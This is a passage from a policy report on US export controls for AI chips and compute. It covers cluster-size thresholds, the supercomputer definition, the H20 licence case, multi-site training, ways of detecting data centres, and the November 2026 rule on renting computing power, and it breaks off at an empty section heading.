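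This does not necessarily make the limit obsolete under the test that Goodman and colleagues proposed, because their lower bound also depended on how many machines a country could obtain. A run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days would need about 37,000 Ascend 910Cs at 40% utilisation, and Huawei's manufacturing partners have had trouble producing enough working chips. The controls on memory and chipmaking equipment are meant to limit how many they can make. Whether the controls succeed depends on factory output, and there is little reliable public data on that.

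LineShine, the Chinese supercomputer described in the second section, is better evidence of China's progress in simulation than in AI. US controls did not stop China from building an exascale machine with domestic processors, but the machine would probably need more than a year to complete a training run slightly above 10^26 FLOP. Its ranking is also no guide to what the processors cost or how many more China could make.

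The United States has also tried to limit the spread of these chips. In May 2025, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate US export rules, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports. BIS advised companies to check that the supplier had all the required licences. The warning could discourage buyers outside China, but it is unlikely to affect Chinese companies whose government wants them to use domestic hardware.

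### The dispute over the controls

In its 2023 rule, BIS justified the controls on military grounds, arguing that advanced AI could help China design weapons of mass destruction, improve battlefield decisions and carry out cyberattacks. Because the same chips can train a chatbot or a military system, BIS controls the hardware without waiting for proof of how a buyer will use it. Supporters can point out that the controls are useful even if they only slow Chinese AI, since developers forced to use fewer or worse chips need more time and money for each model.

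Chipmakers reply that the controls may weaken the industry on which US security depends. The US semiconductor trade association, SIA (2025), calls semiconductors the backbone of AI and says American leadership in them strengthens the economy and national security. Companies that commented on the 2022 rule warned that foreign suppliers would remove US components from their products to avoid it. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, argued that shutting American companies out of China helped their Chinese competitors.

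China once provided at least a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, so the lost sales are substantial, but they have not yet left Nvidia short of money for research. In early 2026 it reported revenue growth of 73% for a quarter in which it earned nothing from H200 sales to China. The more serious concern for the industry is that Chinese developers may write their software for Huawei's chips and later have no reason to return to Nvidia.

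The US government partly accepted this argument when it allowed H200 sales. Tom's Hardware reports that officials hoped access to an older chip would slow China's push for independence while the newest chips stayed out of reach. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said the sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Critics can answer that the H200 is still powerful enough to train frontier models, so the United States would give up part of its lead in exchange for customers it might lose anyway.

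China's government rejects the controls as an abuse of national security meant to hold back its economy. In pursuit of self-sufficiency, it also limited H200 imports, even though its companies needed more computing power. It reportedly feared that chips passing through the United States might contain hidden vulnerabilities. After the November 2026 rule, its Ministry of Commerce promised unspecified countermeasures.

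Beijing's refusal of the H200 weakens the claim that China would give up on its own chips if Washington let it buy American ones. Chinese leaders had wanted an independent chip industry for decades before 2022, as BIS noted in its 2024 rule. Still, the controls probably strengthened their resolve, because every change in US policy gave Chinese companies another reason to distrust American suppliers. Nobody knows how much faster Chinese chips have improved as a result, since we can't observe what China would have built without the controls.

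Even a well-chosen limit on each chip cannot control how many chips a buyer connects. At the same utilisation, about 195,000 H20s have enough computing power for a 10^26 FLOP training run in 100 days. H20s have already been used in a supercomputer.

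## Thresholds on the cluster

Chips that are each below every export limit can together form a machine faster than lawmakers wanted to allow. A law that addresses this needs a numerical threshold, as a law on individual chips does, but it also needs a way to decide which chips belong to the same machine.

### What makes many chips one machine

Lawmakers can group chips by distance, network speed, ownership or shared work. Distance is the easiest to check, because a building's location is fixed and an inspector can walk through it. Network speed is more relevant to training, because chips that exchange data slowly cannot train a large model together efficiently. But an operator can replace the network switches after an inspection.

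Ownership appears in company records but is a poor guide to what the hardware can do. One company may own unrelated clusters on different continents, and two companies may combine theirs for a single training run. Grouping chips by the job they are working on comes closest to the actual concern, but a software change can alter the grouping. A cloud company may divide a hall of 100,000 connected chips among a thousand customers one month and rent all of it to a single developer the next.

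In the United States, the rescinded Executive Order 14110 grouped chips by distance and network speed, while the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) group them by distance and shared work. Neither definition groups chips by owner.

### The line at 10^20 operations per second

The order (Federal Register, 2023) applied to clusters of machines in a single data centre, connected by networking of more than 100 gigabits per second. A cluster also had to have a theoretical maximum capacity for training AI of at least 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed such a cluster had to report its location and total computing power to the government, even if they trained no models themselves. The Secretary of Commerce was to replace these provisional conditions and keep the new ones up to date.

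The order did not specify a numerical precision. The words "for training AI" suggest that 64-bit speed is irrelevant, but developers train in both 16-bit and 8-bit formats, and an H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit.

| Way of counting | Peak speed of one H100, trillion operations per second | H100s needed to reach 10^20 |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 989 | 101,000 |
| FP8 | 1,979 | 50,500 |
| FP8 with structured sparsity | 3,958 | 25,300 |

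Whether xAI's Memphis cluster exceeded the threshold in July 2024, while the order was in force, depended on the numerical precision used to calculate its peak performance. Its 100,000 H100s had a combined peak of 9.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s at BF16, just under the threshold, and almost 2 × 10^20 at FP8, well over it. The order could have avoided this ambiguity by naming a precision or adjusting for bit length, as the export score for chips does.

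The cluster threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s was high compared with the order's threshold of 10^26 FLOP for training runs. At 40% utilisation, a cluster with a peak of 10^20 FLOP/s completes 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. A developer training for 100 days needs only about 29,000 H100s, whose combined BF16 peak is less than a third of the cluster threshold. That developer would have had to report the model but not the cluster. The five exascale supercomputers would also have been well below the threshold. Frontier's 16-bit peak is about a seventh of it, and JUPITER's is under a quarter. Colossus 2, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, would be about fifteen times the threshold.

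The network condition was much easier to meet. "Transitively connected" means that two machines belong to the same cluster if a chain of fast links joins them, even if they have no direct link. A server with eight A100s can exchange data with other servers at sixteen times the threshold of 100 gigabits per second, so the condition excluded few purpose-built AI clusters.

The threshold of 100 gigabits per second did roughly mark the speed below which a network starts to limit training. In the example of 35,000 H100s training a trillion-parameter model, each chip sends about 20 gigabytes per step to combine gradients. This takes 1.6 seconds at 12.5 gigabytes (100 gigabits) per second, while the arithmetic for a step of 16 million tokens takes about 7 seconds. If the eight chips in a server had to share one such link, combining gradients would take almost 13 seconds, and the chips would spend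 much of their time waiting. The order did not specify whether the 100 gigabits per second applied to each chip, each server or the network as a whole.

### The supercomputer definition in export law

The EAR definition is older and its threshold is far lower. Since October 2022, BIS rules have defined a supercomputer as a computing "system" with a theoretical maximum of at least 100 petaflop/s in 64-bit precision, or at least 200 petaflop/s in 32-bit precision, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres) or less. That is the volume of 400 racks, each 4 by 4 feet and 6.5 feet high, covering 6,400 square feet of floor. The space can include gaps between racks and adjacent floors of a building.

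A "system" is any combination of equipment and software that works together to perform a function. When a company asked whether the type of connection mattered, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that supercomputers typically have thousands of cores in one location, joined by a high-speed interconnect such as InfiniBand or Ethernet. Computers connected over long distances through the internet do not qualify. The regulation itself sets no minimum network speed.

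The 64-bit and 32-bit tests give odd results for AI chips, which have lost most of their 64-bit speed. An H100 reaches 67 trillion FLOP/s both in 64-bit arithmetic on its tensor cores and in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The B300, a newer Nvidia chip, reaches about 1.25 trillion at 64 bits and about 75 trillion at 32. The H20 reaches about 1 trillion at 64 bits, and the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, gives 44 trillion for its ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

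The choice of 32-bit format also matters, because the definition refers only to "single-precision (32-bit)" speed and does not mention TF32. TF32 numbers take up 32 bits in memory, but the tensor cores use only 19 of those bits when they multiply, so the result is about as precise as in the 16-bit format FP16. TF32 is also much faster than standard FP32, at 74 trillion FLOP/s on an H20, about 495 trillion on an H100 and roughly 1,125 trillion on a B300.

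| Chip | Chips needed for 100 petaflop/s at 64 bits | For 200 petaflop/s in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic | For 200 petaflop/s in TF32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,500 | 3,000 | 400 |
| H20 | 100,000 | 4,500 | 2,700 |
| B300 | 80,000 | 2,700 | 180 |

A cluster of 2,000 B300s reaches 2.5 petaflop/s at 64 bits and 150 petaflop/s in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so it is not a supercomputer by either measure. If TF32 counts as 32-bit arithmetic, the cluster's speed is eleven times the threshold. A cluster of 1,500 H100s is a supercomputer on its 64-bit speed alone, but the B300s are much better at training, with about three times the H100s' combined peak speed at 16 bits.

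All of these clusters are small by the standards of frontier training. At 40% utilisation, 4,500 H20s would take almost 12 years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. The definition therefore covers ordinary commercial AI clusters as well as the most powerful ones.

The volume limit excludes machines whose racks are far apart. IFP estimated that 2,703 H20s in a standard layout, with four servers per rack and aisles for cooling, would occupy about 15,300 cubic feet. By the same method, the roughly 4,500 H20s required with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic would fill about 26,000 cubic feet. An operator would have to spread those racks over at least 1.6 times as much space to escape the definition. This would take more floor space and longer cables but would not be technically difficult. IFP notes that the definition does not specify whether cooling equipment counts towards the volume or how much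 floor space can reasonably be included.

### What exporters have to know

The definition matters because of a BIS end-use rule, *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, though meeting it does not make a machine illegal. The rule requires a company to get a licence to export certain chips, computers and components if it knows they will help to build, run, maintain or repair a supercomputer in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS generally presumes that it will refuse applications from companies based there.

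The rule applies to many chips too weak for the controls on individual AI chips. One category it covers, ECCN 3A991, begins at 8 trillion operations per second, and the H20 performs 296 trillion at 8 bits. A commenter complained to the Bureau of Industry and Security that the rule could stop the shipment of an ordinary laptop if someone used it in a supercomputer. The agency replied that its definition had clear technical parameters. It also refused to exempt spare parts for machines that Chinese operators had received before the rule existed, because withholding parts would make those machines harder to keep running.

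The control depends heavily on what an exporter knows. Under export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and regulators can infer that awareness when a company deliberately avoids finding out. But a seller may have no reason to suspect that a modest Chinese data centre will later grow. One company pointed out that an operator could quietly add hardware from other suppliers until its machine passed the threshold, and asked for a public list of known supercomputers. The Bureau of Industry and Security promised to keep adding supercomputer operators to its list of restricted companies, and said it did not expect sellers to collect a statement from every computer user in China.

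Sales records often do not show where a chip will run, and they show even less about which chips it will run alongside. Fortune (2025) reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue from customers invoicing in Singapore rose 80% in a year to $10.1 billion, although the company almost always shipped those products elsewhere. Nvidia said that US-based customers accounted for 99% of the controlled data-centre chips billed there.

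BIS can avoid the problem of knowledge by telling a company directly that it needs a licence. To do this, BIS has to find an "unacceptable risk" that the buyer will use the product in a supercomputer or divert it to one, but it does not have to show that such a machine exists.

### The H20 case

The US government used the supercomputer rule as grounds for restricting the H20 in April 2025. Companies had been free to export single H20s to China, but IFP argued that such exports became illegal once the seller had reason to believe buyers would put enough of the chips in one place.

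IFP's main evidence was that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s, which it converted to 1.33 million chips at about $12,000 each. To keep every cluster below 200 petaflop/s, the three companies would have had to build at least 494 separate clusters of fewer than 2,700 chips each. IFP considered this implausible because companies normally build larger clusters to make training more efficient.

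IFP's calculation uses the TF32 speed. With the speed for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic instead, each cluster could hold about 4,500 chips and the companies would need about 293 clusters. That is still far more than anyone would build without a legal reason, so this part of the argument does not depend on the choice of number format.

IFP also argued that Tencent had probably already built a supercomputer. A Tencent software repository mentioned H20s in connection with Hunyuan-Large, a language model that reportedly took 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. IFP calculated that training it with fewer than 2,700 H20s would have taken four to nine months, depending on utilisation, whereas DeepSeek had trained its similarly sized V3 model in less than two months.

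This evidence is weaker. The repository's instructions cover only fine-tuning, as IFP acknowledges. With 4,500 chips, which would still be under the threshold in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, Tencent could have trained the model in about two to five months, which is not a suspicious length of time.

The claim that DeepSeek's own cluster also broke the rule depends even more on the number format used to measure performance. The cluster had 2,048 H800s, which are as fast as the H100 at 32 bits but very slow at 64 bits. Their combined peak is about 137 petaflop/s in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which is below the threshold, and about 1,000 petaflop/s in TF32, which is five times the threshold.

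Another difficulty is that the buyers may have wanted the H20s mainly to answer customers' questions. IFP rates the H20 20% better than the H100 for that purpose. Servers handling separate requests do not need to work together, so a company could argue that they are not a single "system". BIS could reply that the definition is based on theoretical capacity and that the operator could train on the same servers the next day. IFP also says that training now involves generating text.

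The government had acted before IFP published its analysis. According to NVIDIA's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors dated 15 April, officials told the company on 9 April that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. They cited the risk that buyers would use the chips in a supercomputer in China or divert them to one. On 14 April they said the requirement would last indefinitely.

In a note added to its analysis, IFP wrote that the government had found that H20 exports violated the supercomputer rule. Nvidia's filing describes only a risk and does not name a buyer or identify an existing supercomputer. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* repeated IFP's allegations about Tencent and DeepSeek. Nvidia declined to comment beyond its filing.

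The licence requirement also applied to any other chip with the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Concern about clusters led to a new restriction on individual chips, based on properties that the published limits on processors did not include. A restriction on chips is simpler to enforce than a limit on clusters, because the exporter can read both bandwidths from a data sheet.

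NVIDIA (2025) later put the resulting charge at $4.5 billion, $1 billion less than it had first expected. When the government allowed sales again, it did not change the supercomputer definition or settle whether TF32 speed counts.

### Training across several sites

A developer can avoid a single-site definition by dividing its chips among several data centres. Suppose it has 120,000 H100s, with a combined peak of 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s at BF16. If it puts 40,000 at each of three sites, each site has a peak of about 4 × 10^19 at BF16 or 8 × 10^19 at FP8. All three are below the executive order's threshold in either format.

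Whether these sites can train one model together depends on what data they must exchange. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre. If the developer split the matrices of the trillion-parameter model between sites that far apart, the chips would have to merge partial results four times in each of 128 layers, or about 512 times for each piece of a batch. The delay alone would add at least 2.6 seconds per piece. The developer would therefore keep complete copies of the model at each site and exchange only the gradients.

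The gradients for a trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes at 16 bits each. By the usual formula for combining them, each of the three sites must send about 2.7 terabytes per step. With 16 million tokens per step and 40% utilisation, the computation takes about 2 seconds. To send the gradients in the same time, each site needs a connection of more than 10 terabits per second, over a hundred times the speed in the executive order. If the chips cannot compute during the exchange, they are idle half the time, or a fifth of the time with four times the bandwidth.

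Connections this fast require dedicated fibre, which the largest companies can afford. Other companies can exchange data less often. If each site trains its own copy of the model for 200 steps before the sites combine their changes, average traffic falls to about 53 gigabits per second. But the copies diverge between exchanges, so the combined model may learn less from the same amount of text.

Companies already train large models across several data centres. OpenAI has said it trained GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, this way. The developers of the largest models publish little about the speed they lose between sites, so most public measurements come from much smaller runs. In late 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model, INTELLECT-1, on a trillion tokens with chips on three continents. It cut traffic between sites about 400-fold and reported that the chips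 were busy 83% of the time across continents and 96% within the United States. The run took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly one eight-thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. Groups training over the internet have since attempted larger models, but their runs remain far smaller than frontier runs.

Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, warned that such methods might allow frontier training without triggering the rules on clusters, citing DiPaCo, a Google method for distributed training, and work on decentralised training over slow connections. He also noted that California's SB 1047 used the same computing and network speeds as the executive order but did not require the machines to be in a single data centre. Under that wording, the three sites in the example would count together if links of more than 100 gigabits per second connected them. A developer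 that exchanged data only every 200 steps could use slower links and stay outside the definition. The US rule of November 2026 on rented chips also covers more than a single site, since it refers to "linked data centers".

A low threshold is harder to avoid by splitting a cluster. Each 40,000-chip site in the example exceeds the EAR's 64-bit threshold almost 27 times over, so dividing the chips among three sites would not help a company in China. To keep 35,000 H100s below that threshold, the company would need 24 sites. Having to run so many sites, each with its own power supply, staff and network connections, may discourage evasion more than the legal wording does. Splitting does not affect whether a training run crosses a threshold such as 10^26 FLOP, since the total is the same wherever the chips are.

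### Signs visible from outside

Large clusters are difficult to hide because they use so much power. At the 10^20 threshold, the H100s alone would draw up to 71 megawatts if performance is measured in BF16, or up to 35 megawatts if it is measured in FP8. The electricity company already meters this power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes power monitoring as ready to use for rough detection and adds that infrared images can reveal undeclared data centres by their heat.

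Power use is only a rough guide to computing speed. Frontier has a 16-bit peak of 14.7 exaflop/s and draws 24.6 megawatts in its benchmark run, while JUPITER has a peak of about 23 exaflop/s and draws 15.8 megawatts. An inspector who assumed that JUPITER was as efficient as Frontier would underestimate its speed by more than half. The error would be larger for a site that mixed old and new chips.

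Power use also does not show what the chips are computing. Climate and molecular simulations can keep a large machine busy for weeks, as AI training does. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, no published study measures how often power-based detection would mistake such work for AI training. A regulator could use the method to choose sites for inspection, but would need other evidence before accusing anyone of an undeclared training run.

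Satellite images show construction, electrical substations and cooling equipment. Analysts can estimate a site's maximum power from its cooling capacity. Epoch AI uses these images, along with permits and company statements, to track the largest AI data centres. The images do not show which chips are inside, how fast the network is or whether the halls are full. They are also less informative when a company converts an existing building, as xAI did with a former factory in Memphis for its first large cluster.

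Building permits can reveal a project before construction starts, and may list its floor area, electrical equipment and backup generators. They describe what a company plans to build, which may differ from what it installs. They are useful only where authorities publish them, so outsiders can learn more from them about sites in the United States than in more secretive countries.

These signs work best for very large sites. A cluster of 1,500 H100s, enough to count as a supercomputer under the EAR, draws only about a megawatt, no more than many factories and ordinary data centres. BIS cannot expect to find such a cluster from the air and has to rely on exporters, customers and informants. The three sites in the example above would be much easier to find, because the chips alone would draw up to 28 megawatts at each site. But an observer would need network data or the operator's records to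 learn that the sites were training the same model.

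## Controls on rented computing power

A developer can train a model without owning a cluster or importing chips by renting hardware from a cloud company, sending it data and software over the internet, and downloading the finished model. For years, US export law controlled where companies shipped chips but did little to control who used them remotely. Chinese companies that could not buy H100s could apparently rent them in Malaysia or Singapore until the United States restricted the practice in November 2026.

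### Why renting did not count as exporting

US export law applies to commodities, software and technology. A company may need a licence to send one of these abroad, to send it on from one foreign country to another, or to transfer it within a foreign country. A cloud customer uses chips that stay in the provider's building. In 2009 guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) did not cover the service of providing computing capacity. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's reasoning that the provider does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user.

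In October 2023, BIS began to require a licence for shipping advanced chips to any country if they were "for an entity" that was headquartered in China or had a parent headquartered there. A Chinese company could no longer have H100s delivered to its subsidiary in Singapore without a licence. But the rule did not state whether chips were also "for" a Chinese customer who rented them from a Singaporean owner, as National Law Review (2026) explains. Many companies assumed they were not, and operators in Southeast Asia built data centres to meet the demand.

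For training, a rented chip is as good as a purchased one, and the customer avoids the cost of buying it.

### Earlier attempts to close the gap

The Commerce Department first tried to find out who was renting computing power. In January 2024, it proposed that US cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do, and make their foreign resellers do the same. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The provisional thresholds for these reports were the ones Executive Order 14110 set for training runs and clusters. The proposal would have given the government a record of large rentals from US companies, but not of rentals from a Malaysian or Singaporean operator. The department had not completed the rule when President Trump took office in January 2025 and rescinded the order.

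The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute that authorizes the EAR, to add remote access to the activities that BIS can control. The House of Representatives passed versions in 2024 and 2026, and BIS argued for the bill. WilmerHale reported in November 2026 that the bill had not become law.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published on 15 January 2025, required a licence to export advanced chips to anywhere in the world, but relaxed the requirement depending on the destination, the quantity and the buyer. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Multiple Rules Targeting Technology Sector* lists 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, that could have received chips without a licence. In most other countries, each buyer could have received up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) per year without a licence. Larger orders would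 have counted against a national quota of 790 million TPP (about 50,000 H100s) for 2025 to 2027.

Large data-centre operators could have avoided the national quotas by getting advance approval from BIS. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), companies from a list of trusted countries could apply for one authorisation that covered many destinations. Companies from elsewhere, except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, could apply for one country at a time and receive their own quota there. Applicants had to meet requirements on cybersecurity, ownership, staff and suppliers. Holders of the broader authorisation also had to keep at least three-quarters of their AI computing power in trusted countries and tell BIS 60 days before moving chips between countries.

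The rule's control on model weights, a model's trained parameters, would have affected rentals more directly. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations whose developers had not published the weights. BIS would have refused export licences for these weights by default, according to Mondaq's *New Export Control Rule Regulates Global Diffusion Of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The control extended to some models trained abroad on US chips. A Chinese company could still have rented chips in Singapore to train a smaller model, but it would have needed a licence to bring a frontier model's weights back to China.

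Chipmakers objected strongly to the Biden administration's export controls. Nvidia's Ned Finkle complained that the rule covered technology already common in gaming computers and would not improve US security, according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) criticised the quotas for applying to ordinary computing products regardless of how they were used or how small the cluster was.

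In May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to repeal it. In a separate policy statement, it warned companies about supplying chips to data centres that trained models for Chinese customers. BIS described such training as a red flag for possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, according to Mondaq. BIS did not tell data centres to stop ordinary commercial rentals.

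### The licence trigger

The United States restricted those rentals in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which BIS released on 16 November 2026. As an interim final rule, it took effect on publication, on 19 November, while BIS was still collecting comments. It also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule.

BIS (2026) announced in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." WilmerHale sees the wording as a sign that government departments disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

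A company now needs a licence to export controlled AI chips, or servers containing them, if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million aggregate TPP to certain customers. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' export-control scores. These customers are companies headquartered in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo, and companies whose ultimate parent is based there. The rule applies to data centres in any foreign country, including close US allies such as Germany and Japan.

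The requirement continues to apply after delivery. Suppose an operator in Frankfurt has 2,000 H100s and rents 700 of them to a Chinese company, which gives the customer 11.1 million TPP. If the operator rents the customer another 100, the total rises to 12.7 million and the operator needs a US licence, even though the chips have not moved and another company may have imported them.

Several data centres count as one if they are "linked", meaning that a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Digital links are enough, even without a dedicated cable. An operator therefore cannot stay below the threshold by splitting a customer's 800 H100s evenly between Frankfurt and Paris and running them as one system.

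The rule also covers indirect access. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that it applies when a customer from an unrestricted country uses the chips to train models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. Read literally, the condition on supplying models could affect a European developer that rents a large cluster, trains a model for its own business and then supplies it to a client in Shanghai.

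It is less clear whether computing power rented by several small customers should be added together. Holland & Knight describes the threshold as applying to computing power provided to "companies", while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to track the total for each group of related customers. If ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s from the same data centre, their combined 15.8 million TPP exceeds the threshold, although each start-up is well below it.

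The rule does not cover data centres in the United States because, as National Law Review points out, it restricts only exports and transfers within foreign countries. A Chinese company could therefore rent more than 12 million TPP in the United States without triggering this requirement, although sanctions and controls on military uses might still prevent it. Under the customer-identification proposal of 2024, the government would have learned about such a customer.

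### What 12 million TPP can train

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 757 of them are just below the threshold of 12 million TPP and 758 exceed it. National Law Review gives the equivalent as 334 of Nvidia's B200 chips, 223 B300s or five racks of 72 B200s. For the H100 and the B200, the threshold corresponds to a peak of about 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s at 16 bits. The B300 has a higher TPP because its 4-bit arithmetic is faster, so 223 of them reach only about 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s at 16 bits.

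At 40% utilisation, a year of training with 758 H100s produces

758 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

That is slightly less than the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Training in FP8 would double the total if the chips stayed equally busy.

| Training run | FLOP | Time on 758 H100s, BF16 | Time in FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent's Hunyuan-Large (reported) | 3.5 × 10^24 | 135 days | 68 days |
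| European systemic-risk threshold | 10^25 | 386 days | 193 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4 years | 2 years |
| Threshold in California and New York | 10^26 | 10.6 years | 5.3 years |
| Grok 4 (estimate) | 5 × 10^26 | 53 years | 26 years |

A customer just below the threshold cannot train a frontier model in a useful time, but it could train a model on the scale of Hunyuan-Large in a few months or fine-tune Llama 3.1 405B on 100 billion tokens in about nine days. At the $1.80 per chip-hour that Heim used, 758 H100s cost about $12 million a year, so a well-funded start-up could afford to reach the threshold.

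The threshold is also low compared with earlier US policy. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer outside the embargoed countries import more than twice as much each year without a licence. In May 2025, BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, whereas 758 H100s draw about half a megawatt, excluding cooling and other equipment.

Because the rule limits the speed of the hardware rather than the amount of computation, two customers can do the same amount of computation and be treated differently. A company that rents 7,580 H100s for five weeks gets about as much computation as one that rents 758 for a year, but it has ten times the TPP. A company that keeps 700 H100s for three years can perform 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP while staying under the limit. A limit on chip-hours would track training compute more closely, but the operator would not know that a customer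 had exceeded it until well into the contract.

A customer could also rent from many operators. Twenty unconnected data centres with 750 H100s each would provide 15,000 chips, enough for 10^26 FLOP in about 195 days if the customer could train one model across all of them. To do so, the customer would have to link the sites itself and accept the lower efficiency of multi-site training. BIS could then treat the sites as "linked data centers", but the operators might not know about one another. Generating synthetic data or running separate experiments requires no links between sites, so the customer could split that work among operators with little loss.

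The threshold applies to both training and running a model. A Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s in Singapore only to answer questions from customers in Indonesia still crosses it. BIS intends this, because it considers both training and running advanced models a potential threat to national security.

### Who has to check the customers

A supplier violates the rule only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use, in the same broad sense as under the supercomputer rule. Chip suppliers usually deal with the data centre rather than the customers who rent from it, so BIS expects suppliers to examine how the data centre checks those customers.

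The data centre has to find out whether people or companies in a restricted country directly or indirectly own or control any of its customers. The supplier must obtain enough information about these checks to show BIS. If the data centre cannot or will not provide it, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about a restricted use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

These checks go beyond the definition of a restricted customer. A data centre would have to report that an investor in Beijing controls a Singaporean company, even if the company has no Chinese parent. According to National Law Review, BIS wants to stop companies from restructuring or spinning off businesses to escape the rule. Law firms read the rule differently. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes customers under Chinese ownership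 or control as restricted, while most other firms refer only to where the headquarters is.

A supplier that ships chips without a licence must tell the recipient that switching them to a restricted use later requires BIS's permission. BIS can also write to a company to require a licence for particular products or customers, as it did with Nvidia's H20.

### Existing contracts and recommender systems

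Data centres that already provided a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. BIS has threatened "future export restrictions" against any that continue without one. Losing access to US hardware could end the business of an operator that has to replace its chips every few years.

The rule leaves parts of this procedure unclear. It does not define "significant volume", although A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) says it is reasonable to assume the same 12 million TPP. Operators must obtain the licence within 90 days, not just apply for it, and Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that the rule does not explain what happens if BIS has not decided by then. WilmerHale adds that BIS never identifies which existing prohibition such a licence would lift.

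BIS will review applications case by case, without publishing the factors it will weigh. This is more favourable than its policy on most direct chip sales to Chinese companies, which it refuses by default. A Chinese company might therefore receive permission to rent chips that it could not buy. Nobody will know how likely this is until BIS has decided some applications.

The licence requirement does not apply to computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content for users of online shops and social media. Systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software do not qualify for this exemption. The supplier must report who the customer is, the amount of computing power and the checks it has performed. Katten found a contradiction in the rule, because its introduction suggests that operators serving recommender systems can continue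 for 90 days but then need a licence.

### New licence destinations

BIS also considers some countries likely smuggling routes. Exporters now need a licence to send any number of advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS will consider each country's own export controls and its cooperation with US enforcement. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries.

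Recipients that are based in the United States or have an American parent company are exempt from this requirement. Their suppliers must send BIS monthly reports listing the companies involved, the final destination, the product, its TPP and the quantity, according to another article in National Law Review (2026). The exemption does not cover the restriction on rentals, so a US cloud company in Malaysia still needs a licence to provide more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese customer.

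The United Arab Emirates, which has also become a major site for AI data centres, faces looser controls. Most shipments there require a licence, but BIS presumes it will approve them, and some approved companies do not need one.

A Chinese company could also obtain computing power by designing its own chip and ordering it from a foreign manufacturer. The rule makes this harder by giving manufacturers and packaging companies fewer ways to show that an advanced chip is not a controlled AI processor. These companies also need a licence to deliver certain controlled chips to any country unless BIS has approved the designer or the designer qualifies as "authorized". This affects friendly countries too. Holland & Knight warns that Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorized and face immediate disruption unless they already have approval.

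### Does BIS have authority over a service?

WilmerHale questions whether the Export Control Reform Act gives BIS the power to impose the whole rule. BIS had told companies for years that computing capacity was outside the EAR, and it had supported the Remote Access Security Act as though it needed new authority. BIS issued the rule even though Congress had not passed that bill.

BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of existing ones. The argument is strongest for new shipments. A supplier that sends chips to a data centre it knows will serve Chinese customers is exporting a physical item, whatever the data centre then sells, and BIS has long based controls on how a buyer intends to use a product, as in the supercomputer rule.

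For chips already in a foreign data centre, BIS has to show that accepting a new customer is a "transfer". BIS relies on the EAR's definition of a transfer within a country as a change in an item's end use or end user, and this text plausibly supports its case. An operator could also plausibly answer that it remains the end user, that it still uses the chips to run a cloud service, and that BIS's earlier guidance placed that service outside the EAR.

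Courts may not settle the question soon. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most BIS decisions from the usual lawsuits against agency rules, so a court might consider the question only after BIS penalises an operator and the operator challenges the penalty. BIS could still block future deliveries to an operator that won, because its authority over new shipments is much less doubtful.

### Were the rentals already illegal?

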